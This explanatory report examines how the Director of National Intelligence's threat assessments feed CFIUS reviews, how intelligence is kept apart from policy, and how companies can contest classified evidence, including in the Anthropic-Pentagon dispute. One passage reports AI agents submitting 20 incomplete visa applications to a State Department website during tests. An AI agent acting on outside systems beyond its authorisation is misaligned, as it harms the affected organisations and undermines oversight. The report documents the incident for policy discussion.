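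The Committee cleared the port operator without opening a longer investigation, despite the recorded gaps. If the other agencies had answered the Coast Guard's questions, the process worked roughly as it should have, because one agency identified missing facts and others supplied them. If their answers were inadequate, the Committee cleared the company without knowing enough about it. Outsiders could not tell which had happened because the answers remained classified. Many people in Congress treated the gaps as a sign of danger, though a lack of information about a company is not evidence that it supports terrorists.

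In September 2005, three months before the review began, GAO's *Defense Trade* had criticized the Committee's reluctance to open investigations, which made the Committee's choice harder to defend. GAO also found that some members favored a narrow definition of a threat, while others argued that it left too little room to protect critical infrastructure. Another 45 days might have allowed the Committee to document how it had resolved the Coast Guard's concerns, even if the decision stayed the same.

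Dubai Ports World agreed in late February 2006 to go through the longer investigation after all. In March, as Congress moved to block the deal, the company announced that it would give up the American port operations.

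## Why does the Director have no vote, and does that keep intelligence apart from policy?

The Coast Guard officers who recorded gaps in the Dubai Ports World case did not decide whether the sale went ahead. A year later, Congress passed a law that similarly separated assessment from decision-making for the Director of National Intelligence, but only in the Director's work on CFIUS. Since October 2026 the Director, Jay Clayton, has also chaired a White House task force on AI, where he helps make policy on a technology that his agencies assess.

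### The three provisions

The U.S. Code makes the Director a "nonvoting, ex officio member" of the Committee, so the seat comes with the job. The Director receives the notices companies file but has "no policy role on the Committee" other than to provide analysis. In the Ohio lens maker's case, the Director could tell the Committee that the foreign fund would probably pass the designs to a military laboratory, but urging the Committee to block the sale for that reason would be a policy role.

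Intelligence is harder to separate from policy when members discuss conditions. A Defense official might ask whether the designs would be safe if the fund agreed to keep its staff out of the plant. An analyst can answer by predicting the response of the foreign ministry behind the fund, which might be to bribe an American engineer. But predicting that a condition will fail is close to recommending against it, and the law does not define where analysis ends.

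The law also requires the Committee to ensure that its processes "preserve the ability of the Director" to produce analysis that is independent, objective and consistent with the intelligence community's own standards. This protects the analysis from the Committee's members, who use it and have the most reason to interfere. A Treasury official who wants the investment might prefer the word "possible" to "likely", while a Defense official who fears losing a supplier might prefer "very likely". The law expressly allows either official to ask the Director for more information, but neither should press for a different answer. The statutory paragraph contains no penalty for such pressure and no procedure for an analyst who wants to complain.

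The remaining provision deals with the intelligence agencies' own interests. A foreign buyer might want a telephone company whose network the FBI uses for court-ordered wiretaps, or a small firm that makes parts for spy satellites. The Director may, but need not, write an assessment of how such a deal would affect intelligence operations and any steps to limit the damage, separate from the threat analysis. If the two were combined, an agency that wanted to keep its satellite supplier might be tempted to exaggerate the danger from the buyer. The paragraph does not require the Committee to send the separate assessment to the congressional intelligence committees along with the threat analysis.

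Congress adopted the nonvoting rule in 2007 and added the other two provisions in 2018.

### Why keep analysts out of the decision?

People who have argued for a policy tend to read later evidence as support for it. Suppose the Director had voted in 2027 to let the fund buy the lens maker under a mitigation agreement. If the Defense Department asked for an updated analysis in 2030, a finding that the fund had become more dangerous would suggest that the Director's vote had been a mistake. A Director who had never voted would have less personal reason to avoid reporting the change.

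Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who later ran the CIA's office for national estimates, made the general argument in *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949), long before the Committee existed. He thought that analysts should work closely enough with policymakers to know what they needed, but not so closely that the analysts lost their objectivity. CFIUS law doesn't completely separate the two groups either, since the Director has a seat on the Committee and can hear what worries its members.

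The best-known modern test is Iraq. In October 2002 the intelligence community judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles. In 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgments. It blamed the failure mainly on poor collection and reasoning, but also concluded that analysts had worked in an environment that did not encourage them to doubt the accepted view.

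Paul Pillar, who oversaw the community's analysis of the Middle East before and during the war, was more critical of the White House. He wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that officials had used intelligence to justify a decision they had already made, and that analysts knew which conclusions their superiors would welcome. He and the commission disagree largely about whether influence without an order counts as politicization. A rule like the one in CFIUS law would not have protected the analysts from that influence, since they already had no vote on the war. Such a rule removes the temptation to defend one's own decision, but an analyst may still be tempted to please a superior.

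### What could go wrong without a vote?

One danger is that the members ignore the analysis, since the law does not expressly require them to use it. The Director also can't force a closer look at a deal, because the statute lets a lead agency recommend an investigation but doesn't give the Director that power. If the Treasury and the Defense Department both wanted the fund's purchase to go through quickly, a Director with serious doubts could only write them down and supplement the analysis if new information arrived.

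Writing the doubts down still has some effect. An official who certified to Congress that a deal raised no unresolved concerns, despite a severe warning, would know that the intelligence committees were about to receive the warning. The certification and the warning generally go to different members of Congress, though, so somebody would have to compare them. Pillar complained that the White House went to war without asking for any broad intelligence assessment of Iraq. CFIUS members can't avoid a warning by not asking for one, because the Director must analyze the threat regardless.

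The opposite danger is that the Director decides the case through the analysis, despite having no vote. Most members cannot check a judgment that rests on intercepted messages or a secret source. If the Director reported with high confidence that the fund had already sent another company's designs to the laboratory, few officials would want to approve the sale of the lens maker. An analyst who expected this might also choose words to influence the outcome, and the Committee would have trouble noticing.

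An assessment can have too little influence in some reviews and too much in others. It probably matters least when a powerful department strongly wants a deal, and most when nobody has much reason to defend the deal. Giving the Director a vote would help with the first problem but worsen the second, because one official would then both supply the evidence and judge it.

### Voting agencies with their own analysts

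Intelligence and policy are less separate than the Director's lack of a vote suggests, because six of the nine voting members of CFIUS head departments that contain part of the intelligence community.

| Voting member's agency | Intelligence units inside it |
|---|---|
| Treasury | Office of Intelligence and Analysis |
| State | Bureau of Intelligence and Research |
| Defense | Defense Intelligence Agency, NSA and others |
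| Justice | Parts of the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration |
| Energy | Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence |
| Homeland Security | Office of Intelligence and Analysis, Coast Guard intelligence |
| Commerce, US Trade Representative, White House science office | None |

Because the Director draws on all these units, some of the material in an assessment comes from analysts whose boss has a vote. In the lens case, the Secretary of Defense would vote on the sale and also oversee the Defense Intelligence Agency's analysts. Those analysts might rate the foreign ministry's interest in infrared lenses higher than the CIA did. They might be right, since they specialize in foreign armies, or they might have been influenced by their department's worry about losing a supplier.

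The main protection is that the Director must also incorporate other agencies' views. Analysts at the State Department answer to a secretary who may care more about relations with the buyer's country, so they might err in the opposite direction. But the duty to protect independence covers the Director's ability to conduct analysis and does not mention analysts in the departments. The paragraph also does not stop a voting member from asking their department's intelligence unit for a separate opinion.

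The lack of a vote also does not protect analysts from the Director, whom the President appoints and can dismiss. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director, removed the two officials who led the National Intelligence Council, the community's senior analytic body. Weeks earlier the council had produced an assessment that undercut the White House's claim that Venezuela's government was directing a criminal gang. Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicization of intelligence, but her critics accused her of politicizing it herself. Gabbard was also responsible for CFIUS assessments, though this case did not involve CFIUS.

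The President can also reach a decision that neither the analysts nor the Committee recommended, so intelligence can stay separate from policy and still have little influence on it. In December 2024 the Committee told President Joe Biden that it could not agree on Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel. Biden prohibited the deal in January 2025. President Donald Trump ordered a new review and allowed the deal that June, on conditions that gave the government special rights over the company. The buyer was still a company from a close ally, and the opposite outcomes probably had more to do with how the two presidents weighed jobs, steel supply and investment than with any new finding about Nippon Steel's intentions.

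### A Director with a policy job

On October 4, 2026, Trump named Clayton, who had been Director for only about two months, to lead the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that coordinates federal AI policy. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) quoted Trump as saying that the task force would ensure that "America continues to lead the World" in AI. Clayton is a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the Senate confirmed him as Director in July by 51 votes to 47, on party lines, according to Scripps News' *Jay Clayton set to be tapped as administration's new AI czar*.

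The appointment reversed the arrangement in CFIUS, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chairs and where Clayton has no vote. Clayton chairs the Force, and Al Bayan's *مفاجأة ترامب في واشنطن*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Bessent is a member. DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026) noted that Clayton would now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. The CFIUS statute does not forbid this, because it denies the Director a policy role only "on the Committee".

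The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. According to Hindustan Times, the charter names three vice chairs and lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the members. It also names two outside participants: David Sacks, who previously held the AI role, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Each vice chair leads a committee, CNA reported.

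| Official | Other post | Task on the Force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Chair, and co-leader of a group on the White House accord |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary of defense for research and engineering | Reporting and response |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Critical infrastructure |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Law enforcement and responsibility |

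The accord is a voluntary safety pledge that AI executives signed at the White House in late September. Its working group initially had a second leader, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross.

The Force must write plans for responding to AI threats while avoiding regulation that would hold back innovation or competition, and recommend how the government could respond better under its existing powers. Its report to the President is to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. At the first meeting, the members commissioned a study of AI risks from the President's science advisers, with Sacks in charge. They discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan relayed in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

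The White House gave the Force 120 days, which end on February 12, 2027, if counted from the October meeting. Press accounts differ on whether this is the life of the group or the deadline for its report, and it may be both. The Force is a limited comparison for CFIUS because it is temporary and has no power to license models, while Congress established CFIUS in law. But it shows what happens to the Director's position when no rule keeps the office out of policy.

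In a television interview in September, Clayton opposed a pause in AI development because other countries would carry on, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). In early October, just before Trump announced his appointment as AI czar, he told the Wall Street Journal that the risks from adversaries would grow if the United States were not first, Al Bayan reported. That may well be correct, but it is partly an intelligence judgment, since it depends on how close foreign laboratories are and what their governments would do with a better model. If analysts found that a rival was much further behind than Clayton had assumed, their finding would weaken the case for speed that their own Director had made in public.

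### Incident reports and enforcement

Much of the Force's early work has concerned accidents and break-ins involving AI systems. Michael is to develop a system for AI laboratories to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). In October the Force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

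Their first example was an incident at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. During tests between May and August, its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website. Clayton said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organizations and prevent a repeat. According to MeriTalk (2026), he cited the case as a reason to consider making incident reports mandatory and said of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

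Clayton also said Americans wanted to see the government as "the cop on the beat". The Force has no enforcement powers, and he told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would act on any wrongdoing. The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on November 5. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will coordinate the department's AI cases and serve as its main contact with Clayton's group.

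A company might hesitate to report an embarrassing accident to the Force, because one of the vice chairs is the chairman of the FTC, which could prosecute it. By November the members were trying to reduce that fear. On November 12 they discussed ways for operators of critical infrastructure to disclose attacks and weaknesses "without fear of legal consequences", according to a statement quoted in CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Michael reported progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents.

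A Bloomberg report on the same meeting, summarized in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, cited an unnamed official who said the Force had urged agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, possibly longer, so that AI companies would report them. Bloomberg saw this as a shift from threatening penalties to offering incentives. But a company that expected protection would have less reason to prevent incidents.

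Clayton has to weigh that trade-off as the Force's chair, but as Director he has an interest in one side of it, because the reports could tell his analysts which foreign groups were attacking AI companies. Under CFIUS law, such an interest would go in a separate document and others would make the choice. The published accounts of the Force's charter mention no comparable rule.

### Supporters and critics

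Supporters have mostly praised Clayton's competence and welcomed having someone in charge. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reported that Clayton had received "mostly positive marks" in Washington two weeks after his appointment. A commentary in Mint, *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*, called the Force's responsibility for AI threats "a fine starting place" after a period when Washington had paid the industry little attention.

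There is also a practical argument for having the Director chair the Force. An NSA warning about a new model would reach the chair without passing through several departments, and nobody could shut the intelligence agencies out of the meeting. These advantages might matter more than a clear separation of roles, because the technology changes within months.

Much of the criticism concerns the Force's authority. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said it lacked a lasting strategy authorized by Congress, and her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. Those objections would apply equally if the Secretary of Commerce were the chair, so they do not address the conflict between Clayton's two jobs.

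Critics have raised the question of independence more directly about the small Commerce Department center that evaluates the safety of AI models. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), two former officials said that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that officials would alter or mute the center's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the President could bring the center more attention and money. Clayton's appointment involves the same trade-off between independence and influence, although the center tests models and his agencies assess the people who might misuse them.

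### November 2026

Clayton's policy role grew again in November, when Trump replaced Cairncross as national cyber director and chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to succeed him. Davies cannot serve in an acting capacity while she awaits Senate confirmation, so Clayton is running the office in the meantime, as MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reported on November 23. The national cyber director is the President's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy, a post Congress created in 2021. Clayton now holds both offices whose heads led the working group on the accord.

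The appointment followed a series of outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies. Clayton told members of Congress that the outages appeared to come from unrelated technical problems and system upgrades. On November 22 he said on television that they were neither coordinated nor caused by a foreign state, but he declined to discuss reported cyberattacks on the FBI and the Department of Agriculture (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*).

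He may have been right. A Wall Street Journal story, which Hindustan Times carried as *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, attributed the outages to software patches for flaws that AI had found. But Democrats, who will control Congress from January, had already accused the administration of explaining the problems too slowly. Whether a foreign state caused an outage is a question for intelligence analysts, and Clayton answered it while also helping to lead the government's response. Viewers could not tell whether they were hearing the agencies' assessment or the administration's defense of its record.

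## Can a company see or contest a classified assessment?

A company under CFIUS review has no right to read the classified parts of the Director's threat assessment. A 2014 court ruling entitles some companies to see and answer the unclassified evidence behind a decision, but the most important evidence may be classified.

### Why the assessment is secret

Agencies classify information whose release could damage national security. In a threat assessment, they usually worry most about exposing sources and methods, meaning the people who supply intelligence and the techniques for collecting it. Suppose the assessment of the Ohio lens deal reported that a deputy minister had told three colleagues the fund would hand over the designs. If the fund's lawyers told their client this, the ministry would know that one of the four had talked or that somebody had bugged the room. Removing the names would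 not help much, because the ministry knows who was there.

Agencies generally have to mark the classification of each paragraph, so a secret document can contain unclassified passages. The fund's entry in a public company register, for example, would normally be unclassified. But analysts may classify an ordinary fact if including it in the assessment would reveal what they were looking for.

The U.S. Code requires the Committee to promptly tell the parties the result of a review, but that provision doesn't require it to give reasons. The parties usually learn more from the Committee's questions and from any conditions it proposes. If officials asked the fund to name all its investors and then proposed to keep its staff away from the design files, its lawyers could guess the concern.

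Sometimes the Committee explains its concerns at length. In August 2024 it sent Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel a 17-page letter about the risks it saw in their deal, and the companies replied with about 100 pages, Reuters reported. The law lets parties submit more information at any point in a review or investigation, but this is less useful to a company that has to guess the Committee's concerns, because it may address the wrong ones.

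### Ralls v. CFIUS

The right to see unclassified evidence comes from a dispute over wind farms in Oregon. In March 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four small companies developing wind farms in or near restricted airspace around a Navy training range. Ralls's owners were also executives of Sany, a Chinese manufacturer whose turbines Ralls planned to install. Ralls notified CFIUS only in June, after completing the purchase.

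CFIUS decided the purchase threatened national security and issued temporary orders restricting Ralls's access to the sites and stopping construction, according to Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments, et al* (2014). In September, President Barack Obama prohibited the deal and ordered Ralls to sell the four companies. Nobody had shown Ralls the evidence, and the law firm Morgan Lewis wrote that the government typically shared nothing about the basis for such decisions at the time.

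Ralls sued, and the government replied that the law barred courts from reviewing the President's decision. In July 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled unanimously for Ralls. Crowell & Moring's *Appeals Court Finds Foreign Investor Due More Process Than CFIUS Provided* (2014) explained that the law barred review of the decision itself, but a company could still argue that the government had reached it by an unconstitutional procedure. Courts need clear and convincing evidence before concluding that Congress meant to block constitutional claims, according to the headnotes to the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S* (2014).

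The court then turned to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the government takes away someone's property. A lower court had reasoned that Ralls accepted the risk of losing the wind farms when it bought them without asking CFIUS first. The appeals judges disagreed, because Ralls had owned the property under Oregon law from the day the sale closed. The government therefore had to do three things before taking it, as *Landmark CFIUS Ruling in Ralls Case* (2014) set out:

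- notify Ralls of the official action;
- give Ralls the unclassified evidence on which the President relied;
- let Ralls try to rebut that evidence.

The government could withhold the classified evidence, so whether a company sees a document depends on how officials have marked it, not on its importance. In the lens case, the fund might receive the company register that listed the ministry as an investor, and might show that the entry was out of date. It would not receive the report about the deputy minister's meeting and might never learn that the report existed.

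The ruling also did not return the wind farms to Ralls. The President could have read the company's answer and issued the same order again. The two sides settled in 2015, so no court found out whether a rebuttal would have changed the result.

The decision may help today's typical investor less than it helped Ralls. Most companies now file before closing a deal, and a fund that has only signed a contract to buy the lens maker might have a weaker claim that the government is taking its property.

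### What section 4565(e) allows

In 2018, Congress required any lawsuit over an action or finding under the CFIUS statute to begin in the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court. Ralls began in a trial court, where a company can sometimes demand documents and question witnesses. An appeals court normally works from the written record the government has compiled. Section 4565(e) still bars courts from reviewing the President's decision to block a deal and the findings on which he bases it.

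That record may include classified material. If the court decides it needs the material to resolve the case, the government must submit it "ex parte and in camera", which means the judges read it in private and the company's lawyers do not see it. The court must keep it under seal. The subsection does not provide for a summary for the company or for access by a lawyer with a security clearance. The judges would have to find any mistake without help from the company and its lawyers, who are the most likely to spot it.

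The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act normally requires the government to notify people before it uses evidence from wiretaps or similar surveillance against them in court, and they can then ask a judge to exclude it. Section 4565(e) also exempts CFIUS lawsuits from those rules. If the FBI had recorded the fund's managers discussing the lens designs, the managers could lose their case without learning of the recording.

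Few lawsuits have tested these provisions. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, challenged a 2020 presidential order to give up its American business, and the court put the case on hold in 2021. Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel sued in January 2025, but President Trump allowed their deal before the judges ruled.

### Secret evidence in the TikTok case

Courts dealt with secret evidence more directly in a separate TikTok case that did not depend on CFIUS law. In April 2024 Congress passed an act that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operation or face a ban on the app. TikTok sued in the D.C. Circuit, and that July the government filed statements from the Director's office, the FBI and the Justice Department. The government blacked out long passages in the public versions and asked to give the judges the full text under seal, but TikTok objected because it could not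 answer evidence it was not allowed to see.

In the public part of its statement, the Director's office conceded that the agencies had no information that China had forced TikTok to manipulate what Americans saw. The government's case rested on what China might do later, given its power over ByteDance and its record elsewhere.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the act in December 2024 and said it had relied only on the public record. The Supreme Court took the same approach when it affirmed the ruling in January 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that he was pleased the Court had declined to consider evidence hidden from TikTok. He thought secret evidence raised obvious constitutional concerns, because the other side can normally try to show that the government's evidence is untrue.

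Neither court decided whether judges could have relied on the sealed material, since the public reasons were enough. Those reasons were unusually detailed because Congress had held hearings and passed a law about one named company, and officials had negotiated with that company for years. If the President blocked the sale of the Ohio lens maker, the public record might be a page long, and judges could find it much harder to rule without the classified file.

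TikTok was also able to dispute technical claims, but only because the government had made them in public. It told the court that the Justice Department was wrong about where TikTok's recommendation software ran and who decided whether to remove videos.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tests the same right to answer for an AI developer. CFIUS was not involved, since nobody was buying the company. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. Days later, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

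Anthropic received a letter on March 4 stating the Pentagon's conclusion. It did not receive the documents behind the designation until after it sued on March 9, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The only analysis in those documents was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had also led the contract negotiations with Anthropic. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

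Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic's executives told the court this was impossible. Once a Claude model is running on the Pentagon's systems, the company can't access or alter it, or see what users type. A new version must pass the department's tests before it replaces the old one. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and stopped defending Michael's claim.

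On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on the designation before her. She found that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company for its public statements and denied it due process. She wrote that the risk assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding" of the technology, which Anthropic could easily have corrected if asked.

Lin cited *Ralls* and a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese company that makes laser sensors. That decision applied the same basic rule to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The government must disclose its unclassified evidence and hear the company's answer before it attaches the label, unless it can show a particular need for speed. The government later filed the entire record on the court's public docket, so secrecy did not explain the Pentagon's silence toward Anthropic.

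A month later the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the other designation, which Hegseth had made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The act ordinarily gives a company notice and 30 days to respond before an agency excludes it. But Hegseth had found an "urgent national security interest" that required immediate action, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

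The court upheld the exclusion two to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported that the majority held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it and had given the company a chance to contest them. The majority excused the lack of an earlier hearing partly because war with Iran began within days of the dispute, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

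Anthropic lost in this court despite the technical correction. The majority accepted a narrower argument that the company trains its models and can build limits into them before delivery, so Claude might refuse a task when the military needs it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who wrote the *Ralls* opinion, dissented. She thought that Congress had passed the act to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that it did not cover an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its products.

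The courts disagreed partly because the law before Lin covers sabotage by "an adversary", while the other covers manipulation by "any person". But they also disagreed about whether the matter was too urgent for the Pentagon to hear from the company first. Lin noted that the department was still negotiating with Anthropic on March 4, when Michael wrote to the company that "we are very close here". That makes the claim of urgency hard to accept, although a government at war might reasonably want both a deal and protection if the deal failed.

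On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the court on November 18 to refuse. The exclusion remains in effect for now, and the judges had not answered the request by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that they would probably take the case.

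### Ways to answer secret evidence

Governments have several ways to let someone respond to evidence they can't fully disclose.

| Remedy | What the company gains | Main weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified summary | The substance of the accusation | May be too vague to answer | Analysts' time and some risk to sources |
| Tearline | A less sensitive version of a report | Omits the source and may still be classified | Low if analysts write it with the report |
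| Cleared counsel | A lawyer who can read the evidence | The lawyer can't discuss it with the client | Background checks and secure rooms |
| Special advocate | An independent lawyer who challenges the evidence in private | Little contact with the company | A trained panel and longer cases |

The simplest way to let a company respond to a classified assessment is to give it an unclassified summary. In the lens case, the summary might say that the government has information that an investor plans to obtain the company's designs. The fund could then offer to remove that investor, if it could work out which one the government meant. In 2012, the federal appeals court for the western states held that the Treasury had violated an Oregon charity's rights by using classified evidence without trying to provide a summary or let a lawyer with a security clearance view the evidence, though the error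 did not change the outcome. That ruling does not bind the D.C. Circuit, which now hears all CFIUS lawsuits.

A tearline is a part of an intelligence report written at a lower classification so that more people can read it. Agencies often use tearlines to share warnings with local police or foreign partners. Analysts can write a tearline along with the report, so a company might receive it within the Director's 30 days. But a tearline usually leaves out how the agencies got their information, so a company would struggle to show that the source was lying.

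Lawyers with security clearances can also examine the source's reliability. Lawyers for detainees at Guantánamo Bay have worked this way, reading classified evidence in secure rooms without being free to share it with their clients. The arrangement works less well for technical questions. A lawyer who read that a model had a hidden weakness would need to ask an engineer whether that was possible, and asking might reveal the secret.

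Some AI developers could avoid this problem because they already have employees with clearances. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. A cleared engineer could read an assessment and point out a mistake the same day. But the government controls clearances and could deny access to a company it was fighting in court.

Britain uses special advocates in some immigration and civil cases. An advocate can question officials about the secret evidence and argue that the judge should disclose more of it, but after reading it generally needs permission to talk to the client. America's Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can appoint outside lawyers in a somewhat similar role to argue against the government. It isn't clear whether section 4565(e) allows such a lawyer in a CFIUS case.

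A special advocate is probably the best remedy for an unreliable source, but one usually arrives only after the government has decided and the company has sued. A summary or tearline delivered earlier would cost far less and would reach the people who know the business. Either would have been enough for Anthropic, whose engineers needed only to hear the accusation to explain what was wrong with it.

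### Why this matters more for an AI license

If the government shows its evidence to a foreign buyer in a CFIUS case, it may warn the people it is watching. With an AI license, the threat would usually come from someone other than the applicant, such as a foreign intelligence service. Telling the developer would still be risky, since an employee might leak the information or work for that service. But the developer would normally have good reason to help find the culprit.

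The developer would also know things that intelligence analysts did not. Suppose an assessment warned that a foreign service was using a new model to find weaknesses in power grid software. The developer could check its records and might discover that the activity came from an older model, that it had closed the accounts weeks earlier, or that the problem was worse than the analysts thought. Officials would lose the chance to learn this if they never described the threat to the developer.

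Developers have a commercial interest in playing down danger, so officials could not accept their answers without checking them. But many technical claims can be tested. For example, an engineer's claim that the company can't change a model after delivery is easier to check than a fund manager's claim that he has no secret loyalty to a foreign ministry.

*Ralls* might not give an AI developer a right to see and answer the evidence against its application. That case protected property the company already owned, and an applicant for a new license may have only a hope of getting one. Telecommunications carriers that faced losing licenses they already held could make a stronger claim. If Congress wanted AI developers to have this right, writing it into the licensing law would be safer than expecting courts to find it in the Constitution.

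## How do other American licensing systems use threat intelligence?

CFIUS reviews deals and does not issue licenses, but two federal agencies that do issue them already use threat intelligence. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and internet carriers, takes advice on foreign-owned carriers from a committee that receives an assessment from the Director of National Intelligence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, uses intelligence to describe the attackers that every plant must be able to resist.

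### The Director's assessment for telecommunications licenses

A carrier needs the FCC's permission, known as a section 214 authorization, to run lines within the United States or to other countries. For more than 20 years the FCC has asked other agencies whether a carrier's foreign owners raise security concerns. An informal group called Team Telecom handled these requests until President Trump gave it a formal structure in April 2020.

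*Executive Order 13913* (2020) created a committee made up of the Attorney General, who chairs it, and the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security. When the FCC refers an application, the committee can tell the FCC that it has no objection, recommend conditions or recommend a denial. It can also review a license that the FCC granted years ago and recommend that the FCC change or revoke it.

The Director must write an assessment of any national security threat for each application or license the committee reviews. The deadline is 30 days, as in CFIUS, but the clock starts when the Attorney General decides that the company has fully answered the committee's questions, or sooner if the Attorney General asks for the assessment. The committee has up to 120 days after the answers are complete for its initial review of an application. If the assessment arrives on the deadline, the committee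 has about 90 days left to use it, compared with 14 days in CFIUS. The committee can take another 90 days if its standard conditions would not deal with the risk.

The order requires less than the CFIUS statute. The Director must seek and incorporate the views of the intelligence agencies "as appropriate", and the agencies must pass on anything relevant that they learn during the review. But the Director does not have to identify collection gaps or send the assessment to the congressional intelligence committees, and the order does not require the committee to protect the independence of the analysis.

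The Director has no vote here either, but has more say over policy than in CFIUS. The order names the Director as one of 11 advisors, along with officials such as the Secretary of State and the US Trade Representative. If the committee plans to recommend a denial, a revocation or unusually strict conditions, the advisors have 21 days to say whether they oppose it. If an advisor objects, senior officials must look for a compromise. If they fail, the three members vote, and the Attorney General must tell the President about the objection before the recommendation goes to the FCC.

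This procedure does not cover lenient recommendations. If the committee wanted to approve a carrier without conditions despite a severe warning, the Director would have no formal chance to object. The procedure is therefore more useful to the Trade Representative, who might think a denial too harsh, than to the Director.

The FCC makes the final decision. It says it decides independently, but it defers to the other agencies' expertise on national security. The committee can give the FCC classified information without showing it to the company.

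Carriers had their own worries about the order. Bressie (2020), a telecommunications lawyer, warned that its time limits had "significant loopholes" and that the government would be more likely to revoke existing licenses. The order's text supports both points. The Attorney General decides when the review period starts, the committee can extend it if the applicant fails to answer further questions, and the order sets no overall time limit for reviewing an existing license.

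### How China Telecom lost its licenses

China Telecom (Americas) is the American subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company. The FCC gave its parent an international authorization in July 2001. In 2007 the subsidiary promised the Justice Department, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security that it would take "all practicable measures" to keep outsiders from accessing its American customers' records and communications.

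On April 9, 2020, several agencies asked the FCC to revoke the company's authorizations. They filed a public version of their recommendation, a second version with confidential business information, and a classified appendix. Trump had signed the executive order only five days earlier, so the agencies had presumably prepared most of the case under the old, informal process, and the new 30-day period for a threat assessment could hardly have ended. The public version did cite warnings from the Director's office about Chinese cyberattacks and the possible use of Chinese technology companies for spying.

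The FCC ordered China Telecom to explain why it should keep its licenses. The company replied with a 72-page brief and 15 exhibits, and filed another 62 pages after the FCC opened formal revocation proceedings that December. The FCC's *Order on Revocation and Termination* (2021) came out almost 19 months after the agencies' request. China Telecom had asked for at least 18 months to stop the services, but the order gave it 60 days.

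The FCC gave two main reasons. The first was that China's government could control the company, which was in a position to spy on American communications, disrupt them or send them through China. The second was that the company had broken its 2007 promises. Staff at its foreign affiliates, including some in China, could open American records in a shared database. In 2010 the company had also failed to tell the security agencies about two applications to the FCC.

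The secret evidence included the results of electronic surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The Justice Department gave notice that it planned to use this material, a step not required in a CFIUS lawsuit. It also asked a federal trial court to rule on whether the surveillance was lawful. The court ruled that it was and refused to let China Telecom see the evidence.

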